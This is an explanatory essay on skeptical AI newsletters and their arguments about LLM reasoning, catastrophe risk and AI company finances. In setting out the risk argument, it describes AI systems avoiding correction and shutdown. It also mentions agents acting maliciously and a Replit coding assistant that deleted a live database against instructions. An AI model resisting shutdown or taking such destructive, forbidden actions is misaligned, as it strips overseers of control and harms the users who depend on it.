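# Skeptical AI newsletters, their arguments and their record

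## The newsletters, their writers and two kinds of doubt

Since 2022 a small group of independent writers has built a large readership by disputing what AI companies say about their products, what other people fear from AI, or both. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, writes Marcus on AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, write AI as Normal Technology, which they called AI Snake Oil until September 2025. Ed Zitron, a publicist, writes Where's Your Ed At and hosts the podcast Better Offline. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans and publishes less often than the others. People often call all five AI skeptics, though Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label, and the five disagree on many things, including how dangerous AI is.

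### Terms, and the argument about risk

Most of the dispute concerns large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Its makers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Scaling means improving models with more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is loosely AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Definitions of AGI differ so much that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt people would necessarily know, even in hindsight, that someone had built it.

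Much of what the skeptics wrote is old by the standards of the field, so readers need to know what AI can do now. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps and using software tools. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Its abilities are still uneven. *Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026) describes excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on similar ones, whereas a person's skill at one task is usually a fair guide to their skill at similar tasks.

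The risk argument these writers answer starts with how developers make such systems. Developers train an AI rather than writing its goals line by line, and they have no reliable way to make sure that training produced the goals they wanted. A slightly wrong goal is a nuisance in a weak system, but it can be dangerous in one that can plan over months and act in the world. Almost any goal gives such a system a reason to avoid correction and shutdown, and people may notice too late or fail to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-time researchers on the problem, hold the extreme version. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (summarized by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project), they conclude that a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. Some people add recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps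 build a stronger AI, which helps build the next, faster than people can follow.

"Doom" in ordinary use covers more than this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) separates the risk that people use powerful AI as a weapon from the risk that they lose control of it, and a person can fear the first without worrying much about the second. The term p(doom) means a person's estimated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control. The estimates Axios collected range from 99.99%, given by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, says 10 to 20% and calls all such numbers gut feeling. According to the same article,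 the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The disagreement is therefore mostly about systems that do not exist yet, although AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own in some cases.

### Two kinds of doubt

Capability skepticism is doubt that current AI can do, or will soon do, what its makers say. Catastrophe skepticism is doubt that AI is likely to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The first doesn't imply the second, because even an unreliable system can be dangerous if someone puts it in charge of something that matters. A person may also doubt catastrophe while expecting AI to become very capable, because they think laws, institutions and ordinary engineering will keep it under control.

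Marcus is the clearest case of the first combination. He is a professor emeritus at New York University and founded two AI companies, one of which Uber bought, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. He started his Substack newsletter in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. His posts are mostly short, and the newsletter directory Reletter counted 524 of them by mid-2026, or two to three a week. In October and November 2026 he wrote about a fall in the stock market, omissions he saw in Anthropic's draft prospectus, and AI agents that were attacking American banks. Within one month he was warning readers both that the industry was a bubble and that its products were dangerous.

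That is consistent, because the AI he fears need not be clever. In the 2023 essay *p(doom)*, Marcus distinguished extinction from what he called p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills one percent or more of the population. He thought extinction would be very hard to bring about, since it means killing people all over the world, and Covid had killed about one person in a thousand. But he could easily imagine a catastrophe. In one of his scenarios, criminals who have bet against the stock market use AI to shut down the American power grid, Washington wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict grows into a war. That scenario doesn't require AGI, and in the same essay he denied that "super-smart machines" were close. He worried more about people giving mediocre AI too much to do, for instance in military strategy or hiring.

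He also criticized colleagues who laughed at the subject. He argued that a probability isn't small just because nobody can estimate it well. He accused LeCun of circular reasoning for assuming that people will design AI to obey and concluding that they will always set its agenda. The criticism is fair, but it only shows that one argument for a low probability fails.

Marcus's own number went up in July 2025. He put it at "maybe 3%", in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, after Elon Musk's company xAI released the model Grok 4 and struggled to stop it from producing antisemitic and violent text. Marcus's worry was about a very powerful and reckless person who spreads a poorly controlled AI through robots, armies and governments, and he thought Musk fitted the description. He gave no time span for the 3% and showed no calculation, so the figure is best read as "low, but no longer negligible".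 It is still well under Hinton's. When he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book two months later, he introduced the review to his subscribers with the words ["Don't panic. Don't dismiss."]

 in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to the opposite combination. Narayanan is a professor of computer science and directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor is a doctoral researcher there and previously worked on AI at Facebook. They began AI Snake Oil in 2022 to expose AI applications that did not work or caused harm. One early essay criticized a tool that Toronto used to predict when a public beach would be safe for swimming. They published a book with the same title in September 2024. In April 2025 they published the long essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and its reception led them to change the newsletter's subject and name. They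 now post long essays, often with co-authors, on how AI spreads through fields such as law and software. They also post their research group's tests of AI agents.

They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They compare it to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. In a passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, they object that utopian and dystopian forecasts both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. They announced the new name in a September 2025 post in AI as Normal Technology, where they explained that they expect change to be slow because organizations and laws adapt slowly, "not because capabilities will hit a wall". They thought that readers who had come round to their view after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 had misunderstood the thesis.

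Their skepticism about AI's capabilities is thus mild and specific. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In August 2026 they concluded from two case studies that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. They are much more skeptical about catastrophe. They call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and think that people can keep AI under control without first solving how to give it the right goals. In a footnote to the same post, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives.

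Zitron is a former games journalist who runs the public relations firm EZPR. His clients are mostly technology companies, some of them in AI, according to Longreads' (2025) introduction to a *Wired* profile of him. He began his newsletter to work through his feelings about the technology industry, and neither it nor his podcast was originally about AI. The podcast, Better Offline, is a weekly show that iHeartRadio and Cool Zone Media launched in early 2024. When he announced it, Zitron promised to examine the industry's pursuit of growth above all else. The first episode was about that, and the second was about Apple's Vision Pro headset. AI later became his main subject. His free essays can run past 19,000 words, and subscribers who pay $70 a year get an additional weekly edition, much of it about the finances of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia.

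Zitron doubts nearly everything about the product. In *I Will Never Respect A Website* (2026), whose title refers to ChatGPT and Claude, he wrote that LLMs "do not think, they do not have knowledge", and that nobody can trust what they produce because they will always hallucinate. In August 2025 he wrote in Where's Your Ed At that agents "don't work at all", citing Salesforce research in which they completed 58% of single-step tasks and 35% of multi-step tasks. His claim about agents is plainly wrong as a description of AI in December 2026. Better agents do not refute his point about hallucination, though, since a system can finish a day's work and still get some things wrong.

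Zitron dismisses the idea of an AI catastrophe more than he argues against it. He calls AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development and reach superintelligence within a few years, "fan fiction". If LLMs are as poor as he says, he hardly needs a further argument, but his skepticism about catastrophe then depends on his skepticism about capabilities and weakens if LLMs turn out to be better than he says. The journalist Kelsey Piper complains, in a passage that Pixel Envy reprints, that he piles up doubts about whether AI has uses, whether the uses are worth money, whether the revenue figures are real and whether investors can pay for the data centers. She thinks this leaves him unable to tell the plausible doubts from the implausible ones. That may be a fair criticism of how he argues, but some of the doubts could be right even if others are wrong, since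 a company can sell a tool that works and still lose money on every sale.

Mitchell is the least polemical of the group. She works on AI, cognitive science and complex systems, and named the newsletter after her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Between August 2024 and October 2025 she posted about once a month, usually to explain a research dispute, such as whether LLMs form internal models of the world or what it meant that OpenAI's model o3 did so well on a test of abstract reasoning. She accepts that the models perform well and asks how they do it. In June 2023 she argued at Toronto's Munk Debate against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat.

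Other publications deal more with labor, power and ethics than with what models can do. They include Brian Merchant's Blood in the Machine, Paris Marx's Disconnect and Edward Ongweso Jr.'s The Tech Bubble, all of which Molly White recommends in *Friends of the blog*. Another is Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which published Emily Bender's *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025).

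| Writer | Capability skepticism | Catastrophe skepticism |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Strong: thinks LLMs are unreliable and far from AGI | Partial: extinction unlikely, lesser catastrophes a serious danger |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Mild: expect progress to continue, doubt some specific abilities | Strong: reject the superintelligence account |
| Zitron | Very strong: doubts the products and the finances | Strong: dismisses the scenarios as fiction |
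| Mitchell | Moderate: accepts real but uneven abilities | Strong: argued in 2023 that AI is not an existential threat |

Because the writers doubt different things, the same news affects their arguments differently. A much better model would count against Zitron's account of the products and some of what Marcus says about LLMs. It would hardly affect the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in AI as Normal Technology that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more skeptical of their view. But they also describe their core claim as very weak, almost a tautology to those who share it, and it is hard to think of a single event that would refute it. Their specific claims about forecasting, persuasion and the slow pace of adoption are easier to refute, as is their concession about recursive self-improvement. A crash in AI stocks would support much of what Zitron has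 written about money, but would be almost no evidence about whether some later system could escape human control.

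## The argument that language models cannot reason or generalize

Marcus has made the same argument against neural networks since 1998, long before ChatGPT, and much of his newsletter applies it to whichever model is newest. In outline:

1. A neural network learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs. It does well on inputs close to its training examples and badly on inputs that differ from them in kind.
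2. Reasoning needs rules that hold for any value of a variable. Someone who understands that x + 0 = x can apply it to a number they have never come across.
3. More training data puts more inputs close to some example, so errors become rarer. The network still lacks the rule, though, and there will always be cases that the data did not cover.

He concludes that scaling cannot produce a system people can trust with unfamiliar problems, and that AI also needs the kind of symbol manipulation that ordinary software uses.

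In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) responded to psychologists who hoped to explain human language with simple networks and no mental rules. He pointed out that people extend patterns to words they have never heard. When told "if glork then frum", and then "glork", they infer "frum". He argued that the networks popular at the time could represent such rules but could not learn them from examples. A network built to manipulate symbols might avoid the problem.

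Marcus and his colleagues found a similar ability in babies. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, describes how seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to made-up sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". The researchers then played them sentences made entirely of new words. The babies attended longer to sentences that broke the pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to ones that kept it. The babies could not have been matching the new sentences to remembered words, so Marcus took this as evidence that people pick up abstract patterns very early.

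### The identity function

His simplest example is the identity function, f(x) = x, which copies its input. The network receives a number in binary, with one input unit for each digit, and has to produce the same digits on its output units. The training examples are all even numbers, such as 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, so they all end in 0. The test is whether the network can then copy an odd number such as 1111.

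In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus recounts the original experiments, in which a network was trained to copy binary numbers such as 2, 4, 8 and 12. It could also copy some even numbers it had not been trained on, such as 6 and 14, so it had not merely memorized its examples. But it got every odd number wrong, under a wide range of settings. When given 1111 (15), people answer 1111, but the network answers 1110 (14).

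The failure follows from how such a network learns. After each example, training changes every weight (the strength of a connection between two units) by −η·δ·x, where x is the activity of the sending unit, δ measures the error at the receiving unit, and η is a small constant. The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so x is always 0 for the connections from that digit's unit, and their weights keep their random starting values. The correct last output digit is also always 0, so training pushes that output towards 0 whatever the other digits are. When the network is given 1111, the final 1 passes through untrained weights, and the last output stays at 0. Learning to copy the first three digits doesn't help, because each digit has its own connections.

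*Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) points out that in a five-digit version of the problem, the even numbers lie in a four-dimensional space and the odd numbers are displaced at right angles to it. The training data therefore contain no variation in the direction that separates odd numbers from even ones.

The network hasn't made a logical mistake. Marcus himself noted in 1998 that the pairs 2→2, 4→4, 6→6 and 8→8 fit both "copy the number" and "copy it if it is even, otherwise subtract 1". The second rule turns 7 into 6. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) suggests that people find the task easy because the identity function is obvious to them. They assume that all columns work alike, an assumption this kind of network lacks.

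Other kinds of network can copy odd numbers after training on even ones. *Extrapolation in NLP* describes a convolutional network that does this, and copies inputs of any length, because it applies the same few weights at every position. Marcus never denied this. In 2001 he wrote that it was incorrect to claim such networks cannot represent rules, since whether they can depends on how they encode their inputs. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) he granted that people could fix this particular case in any number of ways. A transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, also applies the same weights at every position, and its training text is full of 1s. The example shows that a network can look as if it has learned a rule when it has learned something narrower. It doesn't directly prove anything about Claude or ChatGPT, so people have to test LLMs to find out whether the same is true of them.

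### From digits to language

Marcus applied the argument to scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that language models improved steadily with more data, and the company was counting on the trend to continue. Marcus objected that the models were improving at predicting words, which is not the same as comprehension. He added that the trend was only an observed regularity and might stop, and he thought scaling was perhaps already near "a point of diminishing returns". One of his examples came from a test of OpenAI's GPT-3 that he had run with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They gave it a story about someone who pours a spoonful of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die.

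He also cited a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a computer game that creates a new dungeon each time it is played. A program built from hand-written rules beat the best neural networks by a score of three to one. He thought this was because nobody can memorize a dungeon that didn't exist before. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that people's models of the world are messy approximations too.

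The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives a practical version of the claim that more data never removes the cause of LLMs' failures. According to its chapter on the future of AI, more than 25,000 people work full time reviewing these failures and writing better answers. They fix the failing prompts one at a time, and a small change of wording can bring a failure back.

This argument reasonably describes many LLMs up to about 2024, but it isn't clear how different a problem must be to count as outside the training data. Companies don't publish that data, so people can easily end up judging whether a problem was familiar by whether the model solved it. A fair test has to change something a reasoner should ignore, or make a problem larger without changing its rule.

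### School arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Apple researchers Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) started from a popular set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. The problems are public, so a model may have been trained on them. The researchers turned 100 of the problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models.

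Changing the names affected the scores somewhat, and changing the numbers affected them more. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, which suggests that some originals had leaked into the training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed how much the scores varied. One small model's best and worst scores on the 50 sets were about 15 percentage points apart. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because luck alone can produce a gap that large. If a model has an 80% chance of getting any problem right, its scores on sets of 100 problems will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and its best and worst scores on 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart.

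Irrelevant information lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Every model the team tested did worse on such problems. The largest drop was over 65%, and o1-preview, one of the first models to write out long reasoning, also declined significantly. Showing the models eight worked versions of the same problem beforehand helped some but not others.

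In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus concluded that nobody could build reliable agents on models like these. The kiwi result supports his view of the models of 2024. In school math problems, nearly every number matters, and a remark about some of the items often means they should be subtracted. A model that follows this pattern will usually be right, but it will wrongly subtract kiwis that are only described as small.

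In June 2025 a second Apple paper drew far more attention. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out a long chain of working before they answer. The main puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2^n − 1 moves. Five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

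The team also used three other puzzles. They ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, let it write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments), gave it no tools, and checked every move with a simulator. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond some size they almost never succeeded. Near that point they wrote less reasoning, although they were well below the token limit. The models did no better when they were given the algorithm and only had to carry it out.

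The result that best fits Marcus's argument came from a river-crossing puzzle. Actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle takes only 11 moves with three pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to solve it. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web has fewer examples of this puzzle than of the Tower of Hanoi. If so, the model's performance depended on how familiar the puzzle was, and a shorter solution did not help.

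In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus wrote that the paper echoed what he had been saying since 1998. He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without mistakes, and that an AGI that couldn't do them would be a step backwards.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written with Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected to the experiments themselves:

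- At about ten tokens per move, a full answer for 13 disks needs some 82,000 tokens, more than the models could write.
- With a three-seat boat, the river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, so the study had marked models wrong for not doing the impossible.
- When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran too few trials to be sure of the rate.

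Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed this reply as a joke full of mathematical errors. The reply did begin as a joke, and Lawsen corrected some of its mistakes, but its point about the river crossing is right. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the river crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Marcus has the stronger argument about the length of the answers, however. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he pointed out that the models already failed at eight disks. The eight-disk answer takes about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit. Lawsen's own calculation shows the same thing, and he suggests instead that the models stopped before reaching the limit. But stopping early doesn't produce an illegal move, and with eight disks the first illegal move typically came after about 40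 moves.

Occasional slips probably explain some of the models' failures, but not all of them. A model that gets 99.9% of tokens right and never corrects itself will finish only about 8% of eight-disk puzzles (0.999^2550). But at that rate it would finish only 73% of five-disk puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than that. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from the output of another model, DeepSeek-R1, and its accuracy still collapsed.

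*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), an independent replication, partly supported both sides. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that answer length could not be the problem. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. But when the researchers used only solvable river crossings, the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-seat boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work. So, at least in this puzzle, Gemini could follow a rule far beyond the sizes at which the models Apple tested had failed.

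Marcus agreed that bigger models might do better, but he thought nobody could know in advance which model was big enough for which problem.

### The proofs of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of the argument, because no training data can contain a solution that nobody has found. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved what mathematicians had long believed about the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Marcus (2026) called the result "Clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, and told readers in the subtitle to check the fine print.

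In mid-2026 it was still reasonable to doubt that AI could write a long proof. In July the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that it could not yet produce a delicate proof of 150 pages, because LLMs tend to cover gaps with plausible filler. In August an Anthropic employee asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which has consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Claude failed, but according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), in the attempt it improved a longstanding result about what fraction of those zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than a week before.

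Both statements were out of date by the end of November. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with an Anthropic mathematician, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" in a statement that Scientific American quoted. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error the day after it posted them.

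On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified it the next day. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional space of a certain kind maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Claude constructed an operator that does not, and the formal version passed computer proof checkers.

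These results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs cannot reason. Claude may have combined techniques from published mathematics, with each step close to something in its training data, but mathematicians mostly work that way too, and if that is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it is not much of a limit. Human guidance does not explain all of the results either. Alpöge steered the early work on the Riemann hypothesis, but the October model mostly worked from one prompt per problem. That model made no reported progress on roughly nine problems in ten, but this is weak evidence that it cannot reason, since people had failed to solve those problems too.

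The proofs challenge some skeptics' arguments more than others. Marcus praised one result in May, but his general argument gave no reason to expect the ones that followed. Mitchell describes AI's abilities as jagged, which allows for brilliant results alongside strange failures, so the proofs don't contradict that description. Zitron's complaint that nobody can trust an LLM's output has little force here, because nobody needs to trust Claude when a computer has checked each line.

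### Whether a proof checker makes the system neurosymbolic

That last point suggests a defense of Marcus. Throughout his career he has called for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, code or logic. When people objected in June 2025 that LLMs could solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program, he called this "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", because code is symbolic. The same reasoning applies to an LLM that works with Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role both in OpenAI's work on that problem and in Buckmaster's.

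The defense succeeds as a matter of definition. Marcus's 2022 Nautilus essay counted AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as a hybrid because it paired neural networks with an older method for searching through possible moves. An LLM with a proof checker is a hybrid in the same sense. The essay also deserves credit for noting that one advantage of symbols is that they lend themselves to formal verification.

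It matters more which part of the system does the reasoning. Lean accepts or rejects a step, but a person or another program has to think of it. According to Anthropic's account of the August work on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude found the result and offered to write it up, and two mathematicians then examined it while Claude and a colleague of theirs produced the Lean version. Only about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with proof code, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean. The network evidently came up with the ideas and often presented them without a formal proof.

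In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus compared LLMs to fast, reflexive thinking and classical symbolic AI to slow deliberation, and proposed joining the two. In the mathematics of 2026, however, the LLM also does much of the deliberation he assigned to symbolic AI. It chooses what to try, breaks a problem into parts and writes the argument, while the symbolic part mostly catches its mistakes.

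Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding answers that a program can check, as Shojaee and colleagues mention in the case of DeepSeek-R1. Symbolic software may therefore have helped shape a network that can later work without it, which would give Marcus's defense some support. But if ChatGPT with a code interpreter is already the kind of system he wanted, his argument is no longer a reason to expect AI companies to fail, since they sell such systems now.

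Shojaee and colleagues had asked how an LLM that can't follow simple steps by itself could write complex code. LLMs can write such code, and agents now often finish a day's worth of programming work. Marcus's reservation has held up better. He wrote in 2025 that the combination of networks and code would also have to work reliably and in general, and that nobody had achieved this.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

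Narayanan and Kapoor's group has measured how far AI agents still are from being reliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, first released in February, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an average score hides what matters to someone who depends on an agent. An agent that always fails at the same tenth of its tasks is easier to work with than one that fails at random a tenth of the time.

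The conference version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The team used 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and working with files, and 26 simulated customer service tasks for an airline. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail. They also asked the agents how confident they were.

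They score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, one that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. All the models scored poorly, and larger models were often less consistent than small ones. Overall reliability, which also includes how well agents cope with changes and judge their own chances of success, improved only a little in 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks.

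Recent models did break the rules of their task less often, and their stated confidence was closer to their real success rate. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but many had more trouble when the team only reworded the instructions, although the newest ones were modestly better at this. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only two sets of tasks and runs each with a single software setup. The newest models in it, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest. The gap may have narrowed since, but two years of slow progress are a reason not to assume it has.

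AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be unreliable at changing airline bookings, partly because it can make many attempts at a proof but has to get each booking right the first time. If a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten, its chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%, and a proof checker can pick out the attempt that worked. If an agent handles each customer correctly nine times out of ten, its chance of serving 50 customers without a mistake is 0.9^50, about 0.5%. A wrong refund has already gone out by the time anyone looks at it, and some mistakes are much worse. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

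So Marcus was right to warn that agents would be unreliable, and the problem has lasted through two years of rapid progress. His explanation fits the evidence less well. The small network in his example always gets odd numbers wrong because it never learned the rule, but agents often complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, so they must be able to do those tasks. Their trouble with reworded instructions is closer to what he described, since someone who understands what it means to cancel a subscription should not be confused when a customer asks to end a plan.

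## The argument that AI companies cannot earn back what they spend

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out, Marcus pointed out in *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* that investors valued AI companies as if trillion-dollar markets were coming, while the companies' actual revenue was rumored to be in the hundreds of millions. Most of that came from programmers, who can spot a model's mistakes, and from people who needed a lot of mediocre text. He thought these customers were not "remotely enough" to justify the valuations, and that hallucinations would put off others. He allowed that revenue could grow a thousandfold, but called this very speculative.

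Demand, much of it for coding, has been much stronger than he expected. The skeptics now put more weight on costs, an argument that would apply even to a product customers like. They argue that training and running models is expensive, and that nobody has a moat, a lasting advantage that stops competitors from copying a product and forcing down its price, because rivals build similar models by similar methods. The companies therefore undercut each other, and they can't easily raise prices later because customers see little measurable return. Investors and suppliers have to cover the losses, some suppliers by financing the AI companies that buy from them.

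Marcus usually argues briefly that models cost a lot to run and that every company sells the same thing. Zitron has argued the case at far greater length, in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (July 2025) and many essays since.

### How a model can pay for itself while its maker loses money

Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model and then sells it for a year. It takes in $4 billion and spends $2 billion running the model, which leaves $1 billion after the training cost. But during that year the company also spends $3 billion training a successor. The table continues the example, in billions of dollars, and assumes that spending on training stops growing in the third year.

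| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the current model | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| Cost of running it | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Cost of training the next model | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Company's result for the year | −1 | −3 | +9 |
| Profit on the current model, after its own training cost | +1 | +3 | +9 |

A model pays for itself if its revenue, after running costs, is more than it cost to train. But the company makes a profit in a given year only if that amount is also more than the next model costs to train. Here each model brings in twice its training cost after running costs, while the next model costs three times as much to train as the current one in the first two years and the same amount in the third.

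So a growing loss doesn't prove that a company loses money on what it sells. But k can fall if a rival releases something better or a price war starts. If a better rival ends sales of the first model after six months, that model brings in $2 billion, costs $1 billion to run and only just pays for its training. The company also can't safely stop at year 3 if its customers would leave for whoever trains the next, bigger model.

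Zitron makes a related complaint in *Why Are We Still Doing This?* (March 2026). AI companies often quote their gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, without counting the cost of training. He calls this deceptive because an AI company can never stop training. That is too harsh, since companies commonly leave research out of gross margin, but he is right that gross margin is weak evidence of whether an AI company can make money.

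According to leaked figures in AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, Anthropic had a gross margin of 40% in 2025 and spent $4.1 billion on training. Its revenue was about $4.6 billion, which left about $1.8 billion after running costs, less than half of what it spent on training. But in the first nine months of 2026 it took in $33.2 billion, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the same margin, that would leave about $13 billion, three times its 2025 training costs. The comparison is rough because it ignores salaries, and because Anthropic probably trained some of the models it sold in 2026 that same year. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's k is well above 1.

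### Subscriptions and token billing

Zitron's essay is mostly about running costs. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, but every token they use costs the company money. He writes that someone with a $20 Claude subscription could use up to $163 worth of computing, which he estimates would cost Anthropic about $101. If Anthropic raised the price to cover that, most consumers would leave. If it charged by the token instead, customers would resent paying for the model's mistakes and couldn't budget, because nobody knows in advance how many tokens a task will take. He sees no chance that most subscriptions will become metered accounts.

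His example is a company that pays $200 a month for each of its 100 engineers, or $240,000 a year. If each engineer used $10 worth of tokens a day, metered billing would cost $365,000 a year. At $25 a day it would cost $912,500, against salaries of $12.5 million. These figures are based on 365 working days a year. With 250, $10 a day comes to $250,000, almost the same as the subscriptions, and $25 a day comes to $625,000, or 5% of salaries. The example also leaves out what the engineers produce. If they got 10% more done, spending 5% of salaries on tokens would be a bargain.

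Metered billing, in which customers pay for what they use, brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). This shows that plenty of customers will accept token billing, though not that subscribers switched to it. Zitron's warning about unpredictable bills seems to have held up better. In May 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about LLMs, passed on an anonymous report in Axios that one company had spent half a billion dollars in a month because it forgot to limit its employees' use of Claude.

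### Operating losses and accounting charges

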